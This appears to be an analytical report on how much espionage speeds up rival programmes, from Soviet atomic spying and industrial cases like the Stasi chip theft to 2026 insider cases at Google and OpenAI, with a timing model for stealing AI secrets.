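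Hall's material reached Moscow before Fuchs's Los Alamos secrets did, according to Smithsonian Magazine. It was less detailed than Fuchs's but gave the Soviets a second source for the design, which made it less likely that the Americans were deliberately deceiving them. Altogether, spies handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material from the project.

Estimates of the time this saved run from nothing to about three years:

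- Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the usual source for a saving of two to three years. His reasoning is that Soviet physicists were good enough to get there without help, only more slowly. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising his view, speaks more cautiously of "months or even years".
- Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a press report from November 1950, gives one to two years for Fuchs alone. The estimate came from Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, at a time when nobody in the West could check it against Soviet records.
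- A more recent estimate in History Today's *Catching Fuchs* is six months to two years, again for Fuchs alone.
- Fuchs himself told his interrogators that he had saved the Soviets at least one year and perhaps several.
- Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), leaves open whether they saved any time, since they checked the stolen data so laboriously. He accepts that it spared them a lot of uncertainty.

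All of these are judgements about a history that didn't happen. Still, one can work out roughly why the saving was limited. A country needs both a design and enough plutonium or enriched uranium, so

date of the bomb = the later of (design ready, material ready).

A stolen design gets a country the bomb sooner only if it would otherwise have had the fissile material before it had a working design. Fuchs reasoned this way himself, and thought his information had let the Soviets start on the explosive part early and have it ready when the plutonium was.

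Finding uranium was a serious problem for the Soviet Union. In August 1945 it did not know where its supply would come from, and it found the large deposits in eastern Germany only in 1946. A Soviet team searching Germany in 1945 had come across 100 tons of uranium oxide in Neustadt. Kurchatov thought this saved a year on the first experimental reactor, so one lucky find may have saved as much time as Fuchs did by the lower estimates.

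The Soviets still had to mine uranium and build and run the plants, and no document from Los Alamos could replace that labor. Problems shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss the date. By 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cites, over 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, about half of them finding and mining uranium.

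The Soviet enrichment plants provide a rough check on the higher estimates. They produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and without it the Soviets could not have built the simpler uranium bomb. If their own work on implosion had failed, they would have had to wait for that bomb until at least 16 months after the actual test. If they had solved implosion by themselves before then, the stolen design saved them less time. A saving of about one to two years therefore seems reasonable, which would mean that spying shortened a crash programme from five or six years to four.

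Distrust limited some of what the Soviets gained from espionage. Beria trusted neither his sources nor his scientists, and he used the stolen data largely to check the scientists' work. Kurchatov could not tell most of his staff where his hints came from, so they credited his intuition and did the experiments themselves. In accounts published in the 1990s, Russian scientists acknowledged that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches but said it had left them many questions to solve.

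Stolen research can also mislead the state that steals it. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon than the atomic bomb. In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), Holloway reported new Russian evidence that these ideas gave the Soviets no workable design. Soviet physicists kept trying to make the American concept work until early 1954, although Los Alamos had found its main points to be wrong by 1950. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb came from a separate idea of Andrei Sakharov's. A spy in an AI lab could similarly mislead his own side by reporting a promising method a month before the lab gave up on it.

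### Did the spying make the rivalry more dangerous?

Getting the bomb even a year or two earlier may have mattered. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to deter the Americans. Without the spies, the Korean War might have started later or not at all.

The discovery of the spies also had political effects. The exposure in 1946 of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had also spied for Moscow, may have made governments less likely to hand control of nuclear weapons to an international body. Fuchs confessed in writing four days before President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. Holloway thinks this was too late to affect that decision, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) concludes that the Fuchs revelations influenced Truman's second directive on the weapon.

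Some people who study AI governance conclude from this history that spying on AI projects would make a disaster more likely, whichever side did it. They draw on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team in the model has an ability *c* and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI is safe.

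Suppose the leader's ability exceeds its rival's by 0.6. The leader can take precautions of just under 0.6 and still beat a rival that takes none, which leaves a risk of disaster of just over 40 per cent. If a spy halves the lead to 0.3, the leader can be sure of winning only with precautions below 0.3, and the risk rises to just over 70 per cent. Enmity raises the risk further, because a team that dreads the other side's victory will give up more safety to prevent it. Spying narrows the lead, lets each side see how close the other is and, once discovered, adds to the enmity, all of which raise the risk in the model.

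There are good objections. A leader takes more care only if it knows it is ahead, and where everything is secret it may need spies to find that out. This is less of a problem than it was in 1945 because AI labs announce most of what their models can do, though a rival might not believe the announcements. Governments also expect to be spied on, so an ordinary case may change little, whereas discovering that a trusted scientist like Fuchs is a spy comes as a shock. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe later found that a close race can sometimes be safer, because a team that is hopelessly behind has more reason to gamble. No model of this kind includes everything a frightened government might do, such as sabotage or an attack.

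The argument supports Aschenbrenner's worry about thefts that only shorten a lead. But it depends on how much spying increases hostility, which had many other causes in the early Cold War.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

AI labs, like the Manhattan Project, depend on a few people with scarce skills. Dean thought only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and Fuchs was one of the people who knew how. When so few candidates can do the work, a respected colleague's recommendation has a lot of influence, and a project in a hurry won't wait for a background investigation to finish before filling a job.

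Some AI researchers might also volunteer secrets, as Hall did. No government today has an ideology that appeals to educated people all over the world as Soviet communism did, but Hall said he acted because he thought an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous. An AI researcher could think the same about one company or country controlling the most capable systems, without feeling any loyalty to the state that received the files. Others might act out of patriotism towards another country, or because they believe software should be open to everyone.

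The largest difference between atomic and AI espionage is how much work the thief must do after the theft. The Soviet Union had the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945 and needed four years, new mines and industrial plants to make one. Copied weights are a finished product and need only chips to run. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, and a state with too few of them would gain less from the theft. Stolen training methods are more like the bomb design, because the thief still has to build something and would lack some of the tacit knowledge. Those methods may also become outdated sooner than the bomb design, which was as useful in 1949 as in 1945.

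The wartime bomb projects depended on refugees, much as AI labs depend on foreign researchers. But an AI lab may employ citizens of the same country whose spies it is trying to keep out, and that country's government can put pressure on their families who still live there. Treating all of these employees as suspects would also do harm. During the Cold War the United States deported the Chinese-born rocket engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven suspicions of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

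Los Alamos was a wartime military laboratory whose spies risked decades in prison or execution, and few people would take that risk for money. Private companies have no equivalent of the government's clearance system, and an employee who sells a trade secret faces a lighter penalty. Money has long motivated the theft of industrial secrets, and it could matter more in an AI lab than it did at Los Alamos.

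## How long does industrial espionage take to pay off?

The Soviet Union tested its bomb four years after it got the design, with the whole state behind the project. Most thefts of industrial technology have smaller budgets behind them, but they go through the same stages. Let *a* be the time from a state's decision to usable access, *b* the time from access to the theft, and *c* the time from the theft to a working product. The lead time P in the earlier timing model is only *a*. If a state that starts at S needs a finished product before the deadline D, then

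S + *a* + *b* + *c* < D.

*c* is almost zero for some information. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) describes a manager at the Chinese plant of Orbit, an American irrigation company, who gave Orbit's pricing strategy to a local competitor. The competitor could undercut Orbit without engineering anything. But most industrial spies want technology, which the recipient then has to build.

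### Four cases

The table divides four well-known cases in this way. Some dates are approximate, and those for the memory-chip case depend largely on South Korean prosecutors' account.

| Case | Decision to access (*a*) | Access to theft (*b*) | Theft to working product (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan and the Dutch centrifuge designs | None: Khan had worked at the Dutch laboratory since May 1972 when he offered Pakistan his help in September 1974 | About 15 months, to December 1975 | Over 2 years to the first enriched uranium (1978), 8 to 10 years to enough for a bomb (mid-1980s) |
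| Xu Yanjun and GE Aviation | About 3 months from the first contact with an engineer (March 2017) to a meeting in China (June 2017) | Never completed: Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018 | None |
| Samsung's memory-chip processes and CXMT | Months: CXMT started up in 2016 and hired former Samsung staff the same year | Under a year (2016) | About 3 years to a first product (2019), about 7 to mass production of the chips at issue (2023) |
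| East Germany and the 1-megabit chip | None: the informants were in place before the order of November 1986 | 18 to 21 months, to May–September 1988 | Days to a sample (September 1988), but no mass production before the state collapsed |

Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had decided in January 1972 to seek a bomb, but his government had not sent Khan to the Netherlands. He volunteered his help after India's first nuclear test in May 1974. That autumn, colleagues at the Dutch enrichment plant asked him to translate design documents for a newer centrifuge. He went home in December 1975 with designs and a list of the European firms that made the parts, so Pakistan could buy much of what it could not yet make. Its engineers still took until 1978 to enrich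 any uranium, and several more years to produce enough for a weapon.

Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, wanted GE Aviation's methods for making jet engine fan blades and casings from composite materials. According to American prosecutors, he had been cultivating people at aviation companies since at least December 2013. In 2017, a university in Nanjing invited a GE engineer to give a talk, and Xu met him there under a false name. The approach took about three months. The FBI found out later that year, and the engineer was already cooperating with it when Xu sent him requests in early 2018. The case shows that an officer can reach an employee within months, but not that he can obtain secrets that quickly.

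CXMT is a Chinese maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. South Korean prosecutors accuse former Samsung employees of giving it the details of Samsung's production process, which has hundreds of steps. They say one of the employees copied the steps out by hand. CXMT had a product on the market in 2019, and the prosecutors say it began mass-producing the generation of DRAM in question in 2023. CXMT has credited technology it licensed from Qimonda, a bankrupt German chipmaker, so nobody outside the company can tell how many years the Samsung material saved.

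East Germany's attempt to copy a chip left better records. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) quotes the order that the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena placed with the Stasi, the East German Ministry for State Security, on 27 November 1986. He requested documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip, with 1987 as the target year, but the Stasi missed that target. One source delivered manufacturing information on 27 May 1988, a sample arrived on 22 June, and another source supplied the technology for the chip itself on 3 September. Zeiss presented its own first samples to the East German leadership that same month, so its engineers must have done most of the work before the last delivery. The three parts of the delay can therefore overlap, and adding them up overstates the total when the thief already has a serious project of its own.

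### What did East Germany gain?

Individual cases are weak evidence of whether spying is usually worthwhile, but East German records allow a better test. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch kept an electronic database of every scientific or technical item that its informants in the West delivered, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It covers 189,725 items delivered by 2,968 informants from 1968 to 1989. The median informant delivered four items, while the busiest, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344.

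Stasi evaluators had tagged each item with keywords. Glitz and Meyersson, both economists, took the 2,000 most common keywords and matched as many as they could to 16 industries. This let them place 151,627 items, about two-thirds of which concerned computers and electronics. They then compared the flow of items with total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They calculated its growth as

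Δ ln A = Δ ln y − 0.33 Δ ln k,

where A is productivity, y is output per worker and k is capital per worker.

Their main result, leaving out the control variables, is

change in ln(A_West / A_East) over the next three years = −0.049 × R,

where R is the number of items received in the previous three years per million euros of an industry's East German output. The controls cover the existing productivity gap, the difference in patent applications, and anything that was constant within an industry or common to all industries in a given year. R had a standard deviation of 1.4. An industry with that much more espionage therefore saw its gap with West Germany shrink by 0.049 × 1.4, or about 0.069, relative to what would otherwise have happened. That is roughly 7 per cent in three years. The published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), gives a slightly larger figure of 0.073.

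A correlation like this could mislead if the Stasi had concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson tried to rule this out in two ways. They used only the variation that came from informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi could not have chosen with later developments in mind, and, separately, the interruptions that occurred when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate. They also checked whether East German espionage predicted changes in the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which received none of the stolen information. It did not, except weakly for Luxembourg.

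The study does not measure *c* directly. Glitz and Meyersson chose three-year periods because they thought a report was unlikely to change an industry's productivity within one year. With one-year periods, the coefficient fell from 0.049 to 0.031, which suggests that some of the benefit came quickly and more came later. These were mostly improvements to industries that already had factories and engineers, whereas Khan's colleagues had to create an industry.

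Over the whole period the gain was noticeable but far too small to close the productivity gap with West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson estimate in the published paper that without industrial espionage the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper put the ratio at about 35 per cent in 1989. If that is right, it would have been about 30 per cent without espionage. The working paper's own estimate of the loss was equivalent to a ratio only about 6 per cent lower, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the details of the method.

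Electronics is the industry most relevant to AI, because it was changing fastest and the Stasi put most of its effort there. West German productivity in electronics was 376 per cent higher than East German productivity in 1972 and 416 per cent higher in 1989. According to the 2017 working paper, the difference would have reached 562 per cent without espionage. Two decades of intensive spying slowed East Germany's decline relative to the West but did not reverse it.

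Most of what the spies sent was probably of little use. The Stasi rated only 2.8 per cent of the items it assessed as "very valuable", and those had by far the largest effect on productivity. Items it rated as low in value also had a measurable effect, while average ones did not, so the ratings were an imperfect guide. Espionage also worked much better in industries where East Germany was already close to the West, evidently because a country needs good engineers of its own to use what it steals. In the quarter of cases with the smallest initial gap, the coefficient was about 0.39, eight times the overall figure. In the quarter with the largest gap, it was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

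East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. An increase of one standard deviation in the information received was associated with about 0.16 fewer applications per million euros of output, compared with an average of 0.31. Espionage seems to have replaced part of East Germany's own research, although the estimate of its overall benefit already allows for this. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the programme a failure for that reason, and because the secrecy of intelligence work clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson consider it a success on balance. The programme was cheap compared with its benefit, which they estimate at about 4.6 billion euros in 1988. The last head of the foreign intelligence service put the service's annual operational budget at some 31 million in East and West German marks combined.

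According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), the Soviet Union gained less from industrial espionage than East Germany did. It often had trouble fitting stolen technology into its industry and ended up in technical dead ends.

Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 publicly known cases of economic espionage, most against American firms and about four-fifths attributed to China. When the theft succeeded, the victim's revenue fell by about 40 per cent within five years compared with other firms in its industry. There was no similar fall after the 38 failed attempts, which makes it more likely that the theft itself was responsible. They could not measure what the thieves gained, because only 27 cases had an identifiable, publicly traded beneficiary. They looked at trade figures instead and found no sign that Chinese exporters had won a larger share of the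 world market.

The losses were largest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli favor the explanation that theft does most harm when an industry depends on a few long-lived technologies, though they accept that such industries may just be worse at inventing replacements. If they are right, a long *c* is a particular problem for a thief in a fast-moving industry, because the victim may replace the technology before the copy is ready.

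### How long do spies last?

Stolen material goes out of date, but a spy who stays in place can send newer material. How long spies last therefore affects both how much time a state has to carry out the first theft and how much it gains from its access. Herbig's study of Americans who committed espionage-related offences covers 209 people going back to 1947.

| Began spying | Volunteered | Recruited | Caught before passing anything | Spied for under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
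|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 51% | 49% | 9% | 20% | 34% | 37% |
| 1980–1989 | 64% | 36% | 39% | 13% | 22% | 26% |
| 1990–2015 | 59% | 41% | 28% | 21% | 33% | 18% |

Volunteers outnumbered recruits in every period. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 207 people whose route into spying is known, and family or friends brought in the other recruits. The 1980s were unusual because many young servicemen tried to sell secrets and got caught at once. But of the 155 people who passed information, three-quarters continued for at least a year and more than a third for at least five, so a typical successful spy in this group had ample time to complete a theft.

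Herbig calls the fall in long careers, from 37 to 18 per cent, heartening for counterespionage. The real fall may be smaller. Someone who began spying in 2008 and was still spying when she finished collecting cases would not be in her data, whereas the authorities have had decades to discover the long-serving spies of the 1950s.

Nearly everything written about spies has the same problem. It counts only those who were caught, and they may differ from the rest in ways that matter here. A volunteer who walks into an embassy that the FBI is watching has a high chance of arrest, so the true proportion of volunteers could be lower than these figures suggest. Placed agents are especially hard to observe. Taylor and Snow (2010), who compiled a similar list of American traitors, deliberately left out foreign agents sent to penetrate national security organisations, unless they had become US citizens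 and been caught. Kao and Tadepalli likewise warn that their cases may be very different from the typical one. The East German database is the main exception, because the spies' own employer compiled it, and West Germany exposed very few of the informants in industry.

### Why stolen documents are often not enough

*c* is so long partly because documents leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing the work. A spy can copy a document in an afternoon, but its recipients may need years to learn what it leaves out. A document can list every step in making a memory chip, along with the temperatures, gases and timings, but an engineer who has run the production line also knows which measurements to distrust and what has usually gone wrong when half the chips fail. Some of this knowledge belongs to the organisation more than to any one person, because its designers, testers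 and suppliers are used to working together and know whom to ask when something breaks.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying a rival's military technology has become much harder over the past century. International relations scholars have generally assumed that a rising state has an "advantage of backwardness", because it can copy what the leaders spent heavily to invent. Gilli and Gilli accept that this was once true. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* soon after the British did. But in 2019 China was still struggling to build fighter jets as good as America's, despite globalisation, reverse engineering and extensive cyber-espionage.

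Their explanation is complexity. As a weapon gains components, the ways they can interfere with each other multiply. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs, and a thousand form almost 500,000. Most pairs cause no trouble, but engineers have to find the ones that do, and the original developer's documents mainly describe the finished solution rather than the failures that led to it. In Gilli and Gilli's account, the know-how this requires has become more tacit and more organisational. Writing for War on the Rocks, they give the example of software with 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines. At that rate, one million lines would contain 5,900 defects, and a modern fighter runs on millions of lines. They see no shortcut to finding and fixing the defects. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they add that a 0.1 per cent probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine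 aircraft, and that engines were one of the areas where China lagged.

This account is convincing for jet fighters but applies less well to products that can fail fairly often and still be useful. Pakistan could run unreliable centrifuges, replace the ones that broke and still end up with enriched uranium. The argument is also about matching the best system in the world, and a state may be satisfied with one that is a generation older if it gets it several years sooner.

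China's armed forces evidently think copying can work. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) describes their strategy as "absorptive", meaning that they spend most of their technical attention and resources on using inventions from elsewhere. They buy foreign systems, take them apart, steal designs and draw on China's commercial companies. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a critique of Gilli and Gilli, argues that the arms trade often includes voluntary cooperation in production, and that this may spread military technology more effectively than the hacking that Western analysts worry about. People who build something together pass on skills that stolen files don't contain.

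A state can get some of the same benefit by hiring the people who have the skill, which is the best reply to the argument from tacit knowledge. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, American industrial spies travelled around Britain looking for new machines and for workers who could run and maintain them. The American chemical industry later caught up by hiring German chemists, who brought trade secrets with them, and after the Second World War the United States recruited hundreds of German scientists through Operation Paperclip. Kao and Tadepalli mention both the chemists and Paperclip, and describe China's Thousand Talents Program as a recent counterpart. It started in 2008 and had attracted over 7,000 people by 2018. Much of the resulting collaboration was legitimate, but several of the espionage cases they discuss involved the program.

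If the prosecutors are right, CXMT both hired former Samsung employees and obtained copied notes, so an engineer who had worked on Samsung's process could explain what a colleague had copied. But each recruit brings only one person's experience, and a company may need to hire a whole team to recover knowledge that was spread across the old organisation. Recruits also stop learning what their former employer does after they leave. CXMT still needed about three years to bring out its first product. It might well have taken longer without the former Samsung employees, but hiring them didn't reduce *c* to a few months.

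### Which part of the delay dominates?

In these cases *a* ranges from zero to about three months, if a suitable person already works at the target and the state can reach them. Developing such sources takes far longer. East Germany founded its foreign intelligence service in 1951 and was still recruiting steadily in the 1980s. It could not easily switch its informants to a new subject when priorities changed, because most had specific technical training and long careers at particular companies. For a state with no network in the right industry, *a* is better measured in years, as it was for the Soviet agent George Koval.

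The theft itself, *b*, took from a few months to just under two years. The longest successful theft was East Germany's theft of the chip, for which the informants were in place but had to find something specific.

Turning the stolen material into a product usually took longest. A reasonable range for *c* is three to ten years for a new product, and perhaps around three years for improvements to an existing industry. In Khan's case, this step took up more than four-fifths of the time between his offer and a bomb's worth of uranium. The East German chip samples are the exception, because Zeiss had almost finished its own version.

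If a state starts at the end of 2026 and reaches a suitable insider within three months, a *b* of six months to two years means it would complete the theft between mid-2027 and early 2029. With a *c* of three to ten years, it would have a working product between mid-2030 and early 2039. That would be too late for every AI Futures date considered earlier, so a state starting now would benefit in time only if AI secrets are much quicker to use than centrifuge designs or chip processes.

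## What has happened inside AI companies so far?

Most of the public evidence about theft from inside the leading AI companies comes from two criminal cases. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer, of stealing trade secrets from Google. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, of secretly recording meetings there, and he has pleaded not guilty. Nobody has proved that a foreign state directed either man.

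### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Ding, a Chinese citizen, moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him. He wrote software for the data centres where Google trains its AI models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Google hires Ding |
| 21 May 2022 | He starts uploading Google files to a personal cloud account |
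| June 2022 | The head of a Beijing start-up, Rongshu, offers him over $14,000 a month |
| Late 2022 | He travels to China and starts attending investor meetings |
| May 2023 | The main uploads end on 2 May; by this month he is running his own Chinese company, Zhisuan |
| November 2023 | He pitches Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| December 2023 | Google notices an upload and questions him; he resigns soon afterwards |
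| March 2024 | The FBI arrests him on four counts of trade-secret theft |
| February 2025 | A new indictment has seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage |
| January 2026 | A jury convicts him on all 14 counts |
| 20 August 2026 | The judge throws out the espionage convictions |
| 1 September 2026 | The judge sentences him to a day under a year in prison |
| October 2026 | The State Department sanctions his business network |

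According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, Ding copied confidential material into Apple's Notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files. They raised the count to more than 1,000 in the second indictment, which is summarised in EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*.

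The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not concern the weights of any Google model. A competitor with the files would have known a lot about building an AI data centre, but would still have needed the chips and the money. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document from November 2023 claiming that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Zhisuan was still pitching to investors six months after the main uploads ended.

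Google noticed nothing for about 19 months after the first upload. During that time Ding negotiated a job in China, started a company there and pitched it at a conference. Prosecutors said that while he was away, an intern scanned his identity card at Google so that he would seem to be in the office. When an investigator questioned him, he said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google learned of his presentation to investors only after he had resigned.

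Linwei Ding may have started on his own initiative. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* dates the first upload to 21 May 2022, and CBS News' *U.S. charges Chinese national with stealing AI trade secrets from Google* dates the emails with the job offer to June. That offer therefore cannot have prompted the first uploads, though Ding and the man who made it could have talked earlier.

To convict Ding of economic espionage, the jury had to find that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of this for the period from May 2022 to April 2023. The clearest link to the government came near the end of 2023, when Ding applied to a state-backed talent programme and wrote that his product would help bring China's computing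 infrastructure up to international standards. By then he had held the files for months. The ruling means that prosecutors could not show Ding had a benefit to the Chinese government in mind when he committed the theft. It leaves open whether the government would have gained from it.

Ding could have received up to ten years for each theft count. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. The sanctions add little evidence about the Chinese government's role, because the State Department can impose them without convincing a jury.

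### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the conference room at OpenAI

Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had lived in the United States for about 14 years when he joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. He studied at MIT and Berkeley and had been a permanent resident since 2020. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* gives his salary as $385,000, plus $2.2 million in equity. A state would have had to offer a lot to tempt him with money alone.

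*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives the FBI's account of how the engineer, Alfozan, prepared. In about mid-August he asked one of OpenAI's internal AI tools which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met external partners. Between 24 and 30 September someone used a chatbot account in his wife's name to work out how to build a continuous audio recorder, encrypt its memory card and limit its USB connection to power. Prosecutors attribute these prompts to Alfozan and have not charged his wife.

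The recorder was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, made by a company in Shenzhen. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Alfozan hid it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in an executive conference room around 28 September. He had no authority to attend meetings there. OpenAI staff found the device two days later and brought in the FBI. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the building had recorded him near the room on ten days that month.

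By 5 October there was a camera in the room, and it filmed him checking behind the television. On the same day, Gioino reports, he left a bag in a printer room, and security staff found and removed a second board of the same kind from it. When he collected the bag, he sent the company a list of missing items, including cash, sunglasses and a power bank, but not the board. The FBI arrested him on 9 October and OpenAI fired him.

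The bug that OpenAI found cannot have made most of the recordings that prosecutors rely on. Investigators could not recover any files from its memory card. They did find hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Dozens captured conversations at OpenAI throughout September, so something was recording there weeks before 28 September. His phone held photographs of at least one other hidden recorder. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, puts the total at more than 160 hours, including at least one meeting with representatives of a foreign government.

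Prosecutors say he kept transcripts, renamed the recordings by subject and uploaded at least some of them to Dropbox. He had also photographed a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company. Prosecutors have not publicly shown that anyone else received any of this. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

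### Was Saudi Arabia behind it?

Alfozan had contacts in the Saudi government. Prosecutors say he exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in the kingdom. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), the royal wrote in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed Alfozan more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", apparently agreeing. But he said he would not leave until his OpenAI stock had vested.

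The most suspicious evidence concerns OpenAI's dealings with Saudi Arabia. Antena 3 reports that Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. After ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September, Alfozan tried to find out what colleagues had written about the visit. He was also in contact with the ministry in August and September, including with the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. The Saudi side of those talks would have had an interest in knowing what OpenAI was saying in private.

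He also had open reasons to know these people. He was a partner at Raed Ventures, a Riyadh investment fund, and had hosted a discussion in San Francisco that the minister attended. In October he wrote to a member of the royal family about joining an AI start-up after OpenAI's planned stock-market listing. Another Raed partner, Prince Khalid bin Bader al-Saud, had founded the start-up. It is legal for a competitor or a prince to offer a job to a lab's engineer.

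His travel plans are similarly ambiguous. He, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and prosecutors say that a Saudi military official paid for the flight on which his wife and son left after his arrest. According to the defence, as reported in AP's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, the couple had bought the original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation and planned to spend his parental leave in Saudi Arabia, and he was due to be interviewed for American citizenship in November. According to Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, the official was a naval officer related to his wife by marriage, and her lawful stay in the United States was about to end. But the Saudi consulate offered to pay his whole bond, which the judge called "a complete blank check".

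The defence says that he has no covert ties to the Saudi government and was, in effect, an overcurious tinkerer. The tinkering explanation is hard to reconcile with transcripts sorted by subject and a photographed term sheet. But those facts would fit a private motive as well as state direction, since an engineer about to join a Saudi AI venture might want inside knowledge for his own career. An instruction from an official, a payment for the recordings or a transfer of files would be much stronger evidence of state direction, and prosecutors have presented none of these in public.

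A grand jury indicted him on 27 October, only for intercepting oral communications. World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴* says the charge covers about 28 September to 5 October, which leaves out most of the month in which he allegedly made the recordings. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Later that month prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. But the Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that they said at a hearing on 24 November that they had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse said in response to the wider suspicions, "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now".

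Tse released him on a $1 million bond, as The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) confirmed the next day. Alfozan has to wear a GPS monitor and stay in northern California. His trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence wants a delay. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that the government has asked a judge to return him to custody because of his extensive ties to Saudi Arabia.

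### How quickly did the two men act?

| | Ding | Alfozan (as alleged) |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the US before joining | About 9 years | About 14 years |
| Hiring to first theft | About 3 years | About 14 months |
| First theft to discovery | About 19 months | 2 days for the bug OpenAI found, up to 4 weeks for the earliest recordings |
| Discovery to arrest | About 3 months | 9 days |
| Taken | Designs and software for AI data centres | Recordings of meetings, a photographed term sheet |
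| Not known to have been taken | Model weights | Model weights, source code, customer data |

The time from preparation to theft is a better guide to how fast a state could move than the time from hiring to theft. Ding could presumably have copied files in his first year at Google, but he waited for reasons of his own. If the allegations are correct, Alfozan was recording executives within about six weeks of asking which rooms they used. In most of the industrial thefts described earlier, going from preparation to theft took months or years.

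The material he allegedly collected could also have been used quickly. A government negotiating with OpenAI could act on a recording of the company's private discussions the next day. Such recordings would help it much less in building a model, although the room was also used for discussing research. Ding's files were closer to ordinary industrial secrets, because someone would have to build a data centre before the files were much use.

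Both men had lived in the United States for many years before joining the companies. A state would have had to start in about 2010, before today's AI labs existed, to send someone with their qualifications. But it could approach such a person in 2026, and neither company's hiring process could have detected an approach made after he was hired. Alfozan's case also shows that a modest job may be enough. He worked on products, but an employee who can walk through the building can leave a microphone in a room he isn't allowed to use.

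### Hackers, impostors and remote workers

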